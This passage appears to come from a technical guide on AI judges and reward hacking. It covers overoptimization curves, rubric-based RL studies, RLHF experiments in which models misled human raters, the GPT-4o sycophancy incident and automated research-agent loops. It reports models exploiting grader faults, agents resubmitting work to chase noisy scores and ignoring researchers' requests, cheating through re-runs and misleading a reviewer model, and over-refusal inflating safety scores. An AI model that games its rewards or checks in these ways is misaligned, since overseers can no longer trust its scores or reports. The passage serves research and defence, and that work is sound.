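The last item matters because a prompt tuned on the calibration set will make fewer mistakes there than elsewhere, so the correction will be too small. Even reading through the disagreements and rewording one instruction has this effect. Arawjo recommends setting aside separate labelled items for tuning.

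### Errors that remain after correction

Every method here treats the human labels as the truth. If the labellers accepted half of the wrong answers that fool the judge, the corrected rates would approach 66.0 per cent for System A and 66.4 per cent for System B, and A's real lead would disappear. More labels from the same people would only narrow the interval around the wrong numbers. This could realistically happen, since crowd workers missed many errors in confident answers.

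Preferences that human and model judges share are harder to recognize than mistakes they share. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for length on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human quality scores. Length correlated with the human scores at 0.79, and correcting for it made the judge worse at finding the summaries that people rated highest. The correction helped on LLMBar, where the human labels did not favour length. We cannot tell from the SummEval scores whether the longer summaries were better or whether people and the judge just preferred longer ones.

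A calibration set also has to resemble the outputs being scored. Suppose a team measures the judge's errors on System A, then trains a new version that is right just as often but writes wrong answers as convincing as System B's. The judge now passes 70 per cent of its replies. With the old error rates, the sensitivity-specificity formula gives about 67 per cent, an apparent gain of 7 points even though accuracy has not changed. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels gives 64 per cent. Checking J on the old calibration set would not reveal the problem, because the judge still scores those replies the same way. The team has to label a random sample of the new version's replies, and a new sample whenever the outputs change during a research loop.

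## What happens when a model is trained or selected on the score

Training a model on a judge's score can make its wrong answers more convincing, even if nobody intends this. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers can have a similar effect. The answers that a judge badly overrates may be too rare to appear in a calibration set, but they will still turn up with enough selection.

### How selection finds the judge's mistakes

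Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 10 and gets 99 out of 100 exactly right. The remaining one is worthless, but it cites an invented clinical trial, and the judge gives it a 10. A researcher generates several answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n selection. If the quality of the other answers ranges evenly from 0 to 10, the winners look like this:

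| Answers per question | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality | Winners that cite the invented trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.2 | 8.2 | 10% |
| 100 | 10.0 | 3.6 | 63% |
| 400 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 98% |

When the judge chooses from ten answers, usually none of them cites the trial, and it picks a good one. With a hundred, at least one probably cites the trial, and the judge picks that one. The quality of the chosen answer peaks at nine or ten answers and then falls, while the score keeps rising. The judge has not changed, and it would still pass a check on randomly chosen answers.

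Reinforcement learning can go further, because it makes high-scoring behaviour more common in everything the model writes. A model that cited the trial in one answer out of 100 before training might cite it in nearly all of them afterwards. Reward hacking means gaining score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better, and it doesn't require intent. Some model graders have given high scores to answers with no content.

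### The shape of the curve

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human raters, so they could look up the "true" quality of any output. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate it, optimized a language model against the smaller ones, and tracked the large model's score. Two formulas fitted the results, one for best-of-n selection and one for reinforcement learning:

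$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in true quality over the starting model. The distance $d$ measures how much the model's outputs have changed, and it is the square root of the KL divergence:

$$d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

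Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the optimized model writes output $y$, and $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model does. The divergence is the average of $\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over the outputs that the optimized model writes. It is 0 if the probabilities haven't changed. If every output the optimized model writes is ten times as likely as it was under the starting model, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3, and $d$ is about 1.5.

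The constant $a$ reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and $b$ how quickly the judge's errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the reward model and the method, so they have different values in the two formulas.

For best-of-n selection, the slope of the curve is $a - 2bd$, so quality peaks at $d = a/2b$, where the gain is $a^2/4b$, and the gain falls to zero at $d = a/b$. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.25, the peak is at $d = 2$ and the gain disappears at $d = 4$. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites a proof that the divergence under best-of-n selection is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Reaching the peak in this example would therefore take about 150 answers per question, and losing the whole gain would take about 24 million. Under reinforcement learning, quality peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, and there is no comparable limit on divergence because training can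 move a model a long way without generating millions of answers to each question.

An imperfect judge doesn't always produce such a curve. Wahi points out that a judge that adds the same amount to every score ranks the answers correctly, so selecting by its scores cannot lower quality. Random errors can also be fairly harmless. If quality and error both follow normal distributions with the same spread, half of the winner's lead comes from error. More selection then still raises quality, but by less than it raises the score. Wahi cites work in which true quality could improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

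The distance $d$ is not a reliable warning on its own either, because a model can move far in a direction where the judge is accurate. A model can also do badly after moving very little if it started close to a behaviour that the judge overrates.

### Training with a weak grader and a strong one

Two studies from 2026 measured what happens when a model trains on rubric scores from a model grader. The first, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in some runs, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B did so in others.

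The reference judge, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the results but never affected the training. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9 per cent of medical criteria and 75.8 per cent of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on about 92 per cent of each.

Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training grader had started to mark as met since the previous check. They then calculated how much of this new credit was wrong according to the panel:

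$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

For each criterion, $w$ is its weight, $N$ is 1 if the training grader newly marks it as met, and $J$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend. The rise in medicine with the GPT-4o-mini grader was similar when the trained models were two and four times as large.

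A rising rate doesn't necessarily mean more hacking, because it also rises when real improvements run out and the number of false credits stays the same. But scores on HealthBench, the benchmark with physician-written rubrics, also suggest that later training with the weak grader did harm. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini, the weak grader, improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, still well above its starting point. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

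The team also sorted 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36 per cent, the answer met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. In 35 per cent, the grader credited something the answer only implied. In the remaining 29 per cent, the answer mentioned the right topic or a related idea but did not make the required claim.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of causes was nearly the same. Splitting compound criteria should therefore help even with a strong grader.

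### When the rubric itself is the problem

A better grader cannot fix a rubric that leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one trained on medical questions under the strong grader. The panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when they judged with the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they judged without them.

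Without the rubrics, they scored both answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90 per cent of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9 per cent rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the model's answers nearly tripled in length. The share of inclusion criteria they met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly.

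The longer answers contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims. When the model met more of the criteria that require content, the number of false claims tended to rise, but their share of all claims did not. Whether these longer answers are worse depends on the reader. A doctor might welcome the extra detail and spot the errors, while a worried parent might act on one.

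The judges without rubrics also had instructions that favoured the original model. They were told to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That is a defensible view of medical advice, but it means that these judges also applied set criteria, which differed from those in the rubrics. No human experts compared the two models' answers. The result is strong evidence that the rubrics missed qualities these judges valued, and weaker evidence that patients would be better off with the original model.

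HealthBench's own rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5 per cent of the weight on avoiding faults. When the team compared the two models on its questions, the trained model's overall rating was only 0.24 points lower than the original's. This small difference is consistent with the team's explanation, but nobody has tested that explanation directly by retraining the model with more penalties in the rubric.

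### Changing the rubric at every step

In the second study, *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) also used GPT-4o-mini as the training grader. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics and tested it every 20 steps on 1,000 difficult HealthBench questions. Both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the test answers. Sonnet's prices were at least 20 times GPT-4o-mini's, so the team could not use it for training.

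The reference score and GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose together at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72 per cent. The decline was much steeper in science, where the reference score fell from 67.5 to about 46 per cent by step 600. By then, the model was filling its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of its late science answers reached the length limit.

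Yang, Guo and colleagues argue that a difference in strictness cannot explain why the reference judge's scores turn down while the other judge's keep rising. A reference judge that was always 10 points harsher would lower the whole curve without changing its shape. A judge whose errors change with the model's style could produce the pattern, and they acknowledge that the scores alone do not rule this out.

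One remedy is to ignore a random part of the rubric at every training step, usually 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria. The same reduced rubric applies to all answers to a question, so their scores remain comparable. A fixed template that satisfies "is well organised" then gets no credit for it on steps that omit this criterion. This requires no additional grading, and the final evaluation uses the full rubric.

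Leaving out about half the criteria raised the average reference score between steps 400 and 600 from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent in science. The best score during training hardly changed in medicine and rose by about 2 points in science. The main benefit was a slower decline after the peak, though the science score still fell by 16.4 points, compared with 21.5 when no criteria were left out. Leaving out 60 per cent of the criteria gave slightly worse results than leaving out none.

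The medical gains may be due to chance. For a smaller version of the model, the reported gain in medicine was from 23.2 to 26.2 per cent, but when the team repeated that run with the same settings, the model scored 23.1 per cent. The science gains are more convincing because they appeared in all three model sizes and at both dropout rates.

Rubrics often include near-duplicate criteria, which weaken the method. If three criteria all reward clear organisation and each has a 50 per cent chance of being left out, all three will be missing only 12.5 per cent of the time. A second version of the method groups similar criteria and leaves them out together, so the reward for organisation disappears half the time. This raised the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, although the largest gain again depends on which of two medical runs one uses.

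### Adding a known bias to the judge

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly which of a judge's faults the model is exploiting or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by adding a fault of their own. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses the reward

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

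where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary rubric score and $b$ is 1 if a second grader finds a chosen feature in the answer. The bonus $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main experiments. The features were particular words, a particular format, phrases that bless the reader, and self-praise, such as an answer that calls itself thorough. The researchers could then track the clean score and the bonus separately.

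They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each of the four features on health questions and on instruction-following tasks. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus while its clean score stalled or fell. Hacking began at very different times:

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio early in training | Step when hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
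| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. It is above 1 if successful answers had the feature more often. Within each task, hacking tended to start earlier when the ratio was higher. This is plausibly because training reinforces everything in a successful answer, so a feature that often accompanies success spreads even before the model benefits much from the bonus. The result is tentative, with only six runs, but it suggests that a model may first exploit a judge's preference for things good answers already contain, such as detail or headings.

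Hacking also reduced the model's ability. Training on the clean reward raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. A second model-graded test can miss this kind of damage or even give the hacked model a higher score. On Arena-Hard, a model-graded benchmark of general questions, the self-praising model scored 10.5 after training on the instruction tasks, compared with 8.5 for the model trained on the clean reward. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's grader rewards some of the same habits.

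### Human raters under the same pressure

People's verdicts can also become less accurate when a model trains on a reward that imitates them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, from 2024, tested this on tasks with ground truth, so that the researchers could check the raters. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

In the first task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its answer. Thirty-five raters had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the second task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a Python program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The raters saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct verdicts.

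| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model based on verdicts for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

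Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The raters made more mistakes on the programs written after training, but they had not become careless, since they spent slightly longer on those programs.

In a pilot study of the programming task, raters wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, the model's wrong programs often passed every test a rater wrote but failed the full set. They were also harder to read, which made raters depend more on their tests. When answering questions, the trained model gave wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence.

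Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the setup all but guaranteed this result. The original code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model received the question, the two choices and the argument, but none of the passage. The language model often had too little text to determine the right answer, and the reward model had none to check it against, so training could improve little except the persuasiveness of the argument.

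A re-run of the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model gave both models the full passage, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 per cent. With the passages cut again and the other changes kept, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to have depended on more than the missing text.

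Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information on purpose, to reflect realistic human evaluation. Raters with three minutes do not read everything. But the paper did not mention these choices and presented its setup as standard practice. The critics also did not repeat the human part of the study, so nobody knows whether the better-trained model's remaining wrong answers, more than a quarter of all its answers, would have fooled people more often than before.

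The programming result is less vulnerable to the objection, because the model could see most of the problems in full and the reward resembled the raters' own tests. Around a third of the problems were too long for the model to see in full, though, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. The study is good evidence that a reward that relies on the same shortcuts as human raters can make a model harder for them to judge, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens in a well-built pipeline.

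### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for approval gives models an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in products that train on user feedback. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI gives its account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

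The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse. Users sometimes favoured replies that agreed with them, as raters did in several experiments. OpenAI has not published a comparison that isolates the effect of the thumbs-based reward.

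In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict whether a user would press thumbs-up, and that GPT-4o overoptimized against it. He thinks a model trained on several rewards will improve most on whichever is easiest to raise. His explanation fits OpenAI's account, but he is guessing at the details of the reward model.

Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, though none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group and compares their responses with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the positive results and released the update.

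The A/B test was a poor check because it relied partly on the same thumbs buttons as the new reward, so a model that had learned to please users should do well on it. The expert testers were more independent judges, even though they could not quantify what bothered them.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It planned to add an early testing phase for volunteers and to explain each update's known limitations more clearly.

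### Noticing the problem and limiting it

The simplest safeguard is a reference judge that grades the model's answers to a fixed set of questions at regular intervals during training. A team should look for the point where the reference judge's score stops following the training score. The size of the gap matters less, because one judge may simply be stricter. But if the reference judge shares the training grader's faults, both scores will keep rising together, so the team also needs some questions with ground truth, or experts who read a sample of the latest answers.

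Keeping the model version with the best reference score is also selection, but choosing among about 30 versions, as in *Rubric Dropout*, puts far less pressure on the judge than training does. The team should still report the chosen version's score on previously unused questions.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal for early stopping that needs no second judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how likely the same model would be to write those answers without seeing the rubric:

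$$\Delta = \text{average}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $C$ is the rubric and $y$ is an answer written with access to the rubric. The average is per token, so long answers do not get more weight. $\Delta$ is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

With the weak grader, $\Delta$ stopped improving partway through training, as the panel's score did, while the training score kept rising to the end. The correlation between $\Delta$ and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97 in all four main runs. But in the medical runs with the weak grader, using $\Delta$ to decide when to stop, instead of stopping at the highest training score, would have improved the panel's score by less than 2 per cent. $\Delta$ also cannot reveal a fault in the rubric, because its ideal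 is an answer written to satisfy the rubric.

Many teams penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, as measured by the KL divergence in Gao's formulas. The penalty limits the damage only if it is strong enough, but a strong penalty also limits real improvement. Mahmoud and colleagues used a small penalty in all their runs, and the model still learned to exploit the weak grader.

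Reading the training outputs can reveal problems that the scores don't show. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late answers, guesses what shortcut the model has found, and searches for the training step where the model began using it. The agent could see the answers and the overall score but not the bonus. In the six runs with hacking, the best version's estimates of the starting step were off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that read each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six. A person can do a rough version of this by comparing 20 answers from the start of training with 20 from the latest version of the model.

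The team should add what it finds to the rubric. In the feverish toddler example, the rubric could deduct points for an invented study, a false statement about a drug, or irrelevant advice. Penalties are harder to write than rewards because nobody can list every way an answer can be bad, so the team will have to add more as new faults appear.

### Prompts that state the exploit

A team can also improve a model's score by changing its instructions instead of its weights. In prompt optimization, a second model reads the first one's answers and scores, rewrites the instructions, and keeps the versions that score higher. This too can raise the score without improving the answers. Wahi reports that in one production system, a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The revised prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more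 precise at identifying defects than before.

The advantage of optimising a prompt is that people can read it. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) tested this with three deliberately exploitable rewards. The first rewarded a model for supporting the delusions of users who trusted AI, but for giving sensible replies to sceptical users. The second rewarded wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the question hinted at them. In the third, a model had to solve a word puzzle and criticise its own solution, and it could fool the grader by leaving out the criticism.

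Optimized prompts that caused frequent hacking usually contained a plain-language description of the trick. Models that learned the same tricks through reinforcement learning mentioned them less consistently in their written reasoning. Having another model delete those descriptions from the prompts reduced the hacking and raised the true reward without retraining.

The tests favoured prompts in some ways. Biddulph and Carroll chose tricks that a model can carry out without writing down any reasoning, so reading the reasoning should work worst on them. Most of their runs also told the optimizer to look for exploits, and the model that cleaned up the prompts was told which trick to remove. A team facing an unfamiliar fault would first have to recognise it, and an instruction such as "give thorough, well-supported answers" may look harmless even if it leads to invented evidence.

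Even a team that plans to train the model's weights could run prompt optimization first to look for faults in its reward, because reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls in these experiments. If the optimized prompt tells the model to mention a clinical trial in every answer, the team can check before training whether the judge verifies citations.

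## Running a research loop on a judge's score

Prompt optimization is one kind of research loop. Other loops select a training method, a grading prompt or a draft paper. Researchers used to make these selections by reading a table of results, but AI agents can now submit hundreds of attempts and check a leaderboard after each one. With that many attempts, the top score may be too high because of luck or a consistent error in the judge that the agents have found.

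Suppose a judge scores research summaries out of 10, and its scores for the same summary have a standard deviation of 0.5. An agent submits one summary 100 times. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the agent's best score will on average be about 1.25 points above the summary's mean score. With ten submissions the gain would be 0.77 points, and with a thousand it would be 1.62. The summary itself has not improved, so if the judge scores it again, the gain will on average disappear.

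Suppose the judge also gives an extra point to any summary that mentions a replication, whether or not one took place. An agent can then gain a point every time by adding a sentence that mentions one. Rescoring the winning summary will show the same gain, as will adding the sentence to summaries of other papers. Only a judge who checks whether the replication took place will notice the problem.

| Check on the winner | Lucky score | Judge's consistent error | Real improvement |
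|---|---|---|---|
| Same judge, fresh sample | Gain disappears | Gain remains | Gain remains |
| Judge without that error, fresh sample | Gain disappears | Gain disappears | Gain remains |

If the loop tests methods on a set of questions, a fresh sample needs new questions as well as new verdicts, because a method can also score well when the questions happen to suit it.

Luck matters more as a run goes on. If quality and noise both follow normal distributions, the share of the leader's advantage over the average submission that one can expect to be real is

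$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of true quality across submissions and $\sigma$ is that of the noise. When the two are equal, half of the advantage is real, as in the previous section. Late in a run, when most submissions are small variations on the leader, $\tau$ might be 0.1 against a $\sigma$ of 0.5, and the real share is then only 4 per cent.

### Agents that resubmitted the same work

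Arcadia Impact, which does AI safety research, ran several such loops in 2026. In each run, a team of four to six Claude agents received a task and a description of how their work would be scored. Each submission was scored on a hidden evaluation and ranked on a shared leaderboard, and the agents could read one another's findings. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced about 200 submissions.

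In one run, the agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions. Model graders scored the post. The agents soon realized the scores were noisy, and eventually all of them were resubmitting the same text, hoping for a new high score. After about 150 submissions, little had changed except the wording and the order of sentences.

The researchers intervened to ask for better science, but the agents kept following their original instruction to maximise the score. A second run with a different Claude model and no interventions had much the same result. One agent returned to research after a restart cleared its memory of the run, and began collecting data from an online forum. It then lost first place on the leaderboard and went back to trying to maximise its score. The researchers acknowledge that the task may have encouraged this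 behaviour by fixing the post's conclusion in advance.

Their most successful run had a metric that was useless for ranking, because submissions reached the maximum score almost immediately. The agents had to train a model to have a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) that would survive later training. After reaching the maximum score, they built harder tests of their own, used them to improve their methods, and found a way to make the backdoor survive. A repeat went similarly.

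The researchers think that the agents pursued the purpose of the task because they had no more score to gain. That is plausible, but the two tasks also differ in how testable they are. An agent can test whether a backdoor survives training, but nobody can run a comparable test on an argument about Claude's influence, so removing the leaderboard might not have improved the blog post.

Agents can also chase noise when the score doesn't come from a model judge. In a third run, the score was a model's accuracy on held-out data. It rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But one agent had decided that the hidden score was mostly noise and made more than ten near-identical submissions in a row. The team found this by copying the agent's conversation partway through and asking the copy what it was trying to do. An agent could lie in reply, so researchers still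 need to check such answers against the logs.

### Improving several measures at once

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) reports better results. Each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents had up to 48 hours to reduce one fault in a small language model. The experiment covered ten faults, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination and giving in to jailbreaks.

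Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the team's leaderboard, then wrote a description of its proposed method. A monitor checked the code against the rules, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. Some benchmarks used fixed rules and others used a model grader. For each benchmark $b$, the program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed:

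$$\text{closed}_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The method's overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes 50 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 2 per cent on a third scores 17 per cent, whereas an ordinary average would give 34. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

The agents knew which benchmarks they were scored on but never saw the test questions. Another benchmark was hidden from them entirely. For all ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark.

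Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and tested the chosen methods with Petri, a tool in which one model invents conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the replies. They treat only Petri as the final test because the hidden benchmark had influenced the choice. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every fault and conversation length, and gains also held on larger models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented Petri's conversations and judged the replies, so the audits could still miss some of the same faults as the model-graded benchmarks.

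Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. In prompt injection, a model follows instructions hidden in the text it is processing. When one team optimised against a single prompt injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On two others it had not used, the method widened the gap by 11.9 per cent and closed 2.0 per cent of it, respectively.

Chen and colleagues repeated this on a larger scale with jailbreaks. Three teams of eight agents each optimised for a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3 per cent of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2 per cent on JailbreakBench and 79.2 per cent on StrongREJECT, the harm grader described earlier. Chen and colleagues also tested each team's winning method on three measures of refusal that the team had not optimised for, and the average change was close to zero for all three teams.

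A model can also score well on a single harm benchmark by refusing everything. The team therefore rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On StrongREJECT, the rejected methods closed 95.2 per cent of the gap, while the accepted methods closed 43.1 per cent. Without the refusal check, the loop would have selected a model that was safer mainly because it was less useful.

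### How far the gains went

For two faults, Chen and colleagues also ran Petri on methods from different parts of the leaderboard. Petri scores range from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

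Nearly all the improvement in the audit score came between the bottom and the middle of the benchmark range. Above that, the benchmark score kept rising but the audit score hardly changed. This could be the start of overoptimization, but four methods per fault are too few to tell whether the audit gains had stopped or only slowed.

The checks on general ability were also less strict than they sound. A method failed only if its 95 per cent interval on a test of knowledge, maths or instruction-following lay entirely below the untrained model's, which allowed drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. No drop was large enough to fail a method, but a decline across all ten is hard to attribute to chance.

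A search can also end at the edge of a limit. In another experiment, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten faults at once in a model with 32 billion parameters, using Petri's scores as the target. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6 overall, and it only just met the limit on refusing harmless requests. The highest-scoring method reached 48.0 but refused too often. Of the 73 methods that failed a check, 69 failed the one on refusals. A team that sets such a limit should expect the winning method to end up very close to it.

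After the main runs, a monitor searched the agents' logs and found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, an agent had re-run the same model to try for a higher score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The others mostly involved breaking the rules on training data or misleading the model that reviewed proposals. One lucky re-run reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the 39 became a reported method. The count includes only the cheating that the monitor detected, and Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

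They also acknowledge that the best of roughly 150 noisy scores is biased upwards. This matters for their comparison with 28 human researchers, whose best ideas lost to the agents' best methods on all seven faults the humans worked on. The agents also had an advantage because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. The loop only works on faults that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and nobody checked whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

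An earlier Anthropic project had more noise-chasing. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. Agents could request a score based on ground truth as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the model from the luckiest seed, and used it to train the next generation of models.

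Limiting the number of submissions prevented such tricks only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and still used the same tricks. The agents also found shortcuts that none of the researchers had predicted.

Wen and colleagues recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets. When they tested two methods on two new datasets, one method worked on both and the other worked on only one. They also adapted a leading method to Anthropic's production training, but its 0.5-point gain was within the noise. They suspect they set it up badly, so this is weak evidence against the method, but it does show that a high leaderboard score doesn't guarantee gains elsewhere.

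### Loops in production

The same problems can arise in products. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of automated loops that rewrote prompts for reviewing contracts, checking legal compliance and assessing code.

One of these loops produced the jump described in the previous section, where explanation scores rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent with no gain in precision. The optimizer had made every explanation begin with standard text full of keywords that the judge scored highly. Testing the prompt on new documents with the same judge would probably still have shown a gain, because the same words would have raised the scores again.

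Another loop revised a judge's prompt to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings. The optimizer replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no scores, so the software recorded a 3 out of 5 for each missing score. Because 3 was closer to the typical human rating than the judge's original scores were, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop selected the broken prompt, which a person noticed later.

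The loop can also make a correct system worse. In one case, a data error labeled some contracts as compliant even though they broke tax rules, so the reviewing system lost points for correctly flagging them. In response, the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the reviewing system's prompt.

Wahi's work also shows that a judge can seem better than it is when researchers test it on the examples they used to tune it. A judge tuned on 15 code repositories gave exactly the same rating as the reference for 80 per cent of them, but for only 51.9 per cent of the full set of 54. If it still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41 per cent.

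Some of that drop may instead come from the labels. Senior engineers rated the first 15 repositories, but a model calibrated to their ratings labelled the other 39. On those 39, the judge's ratings may have differed from the model's labels where they would have matched an engineer's.

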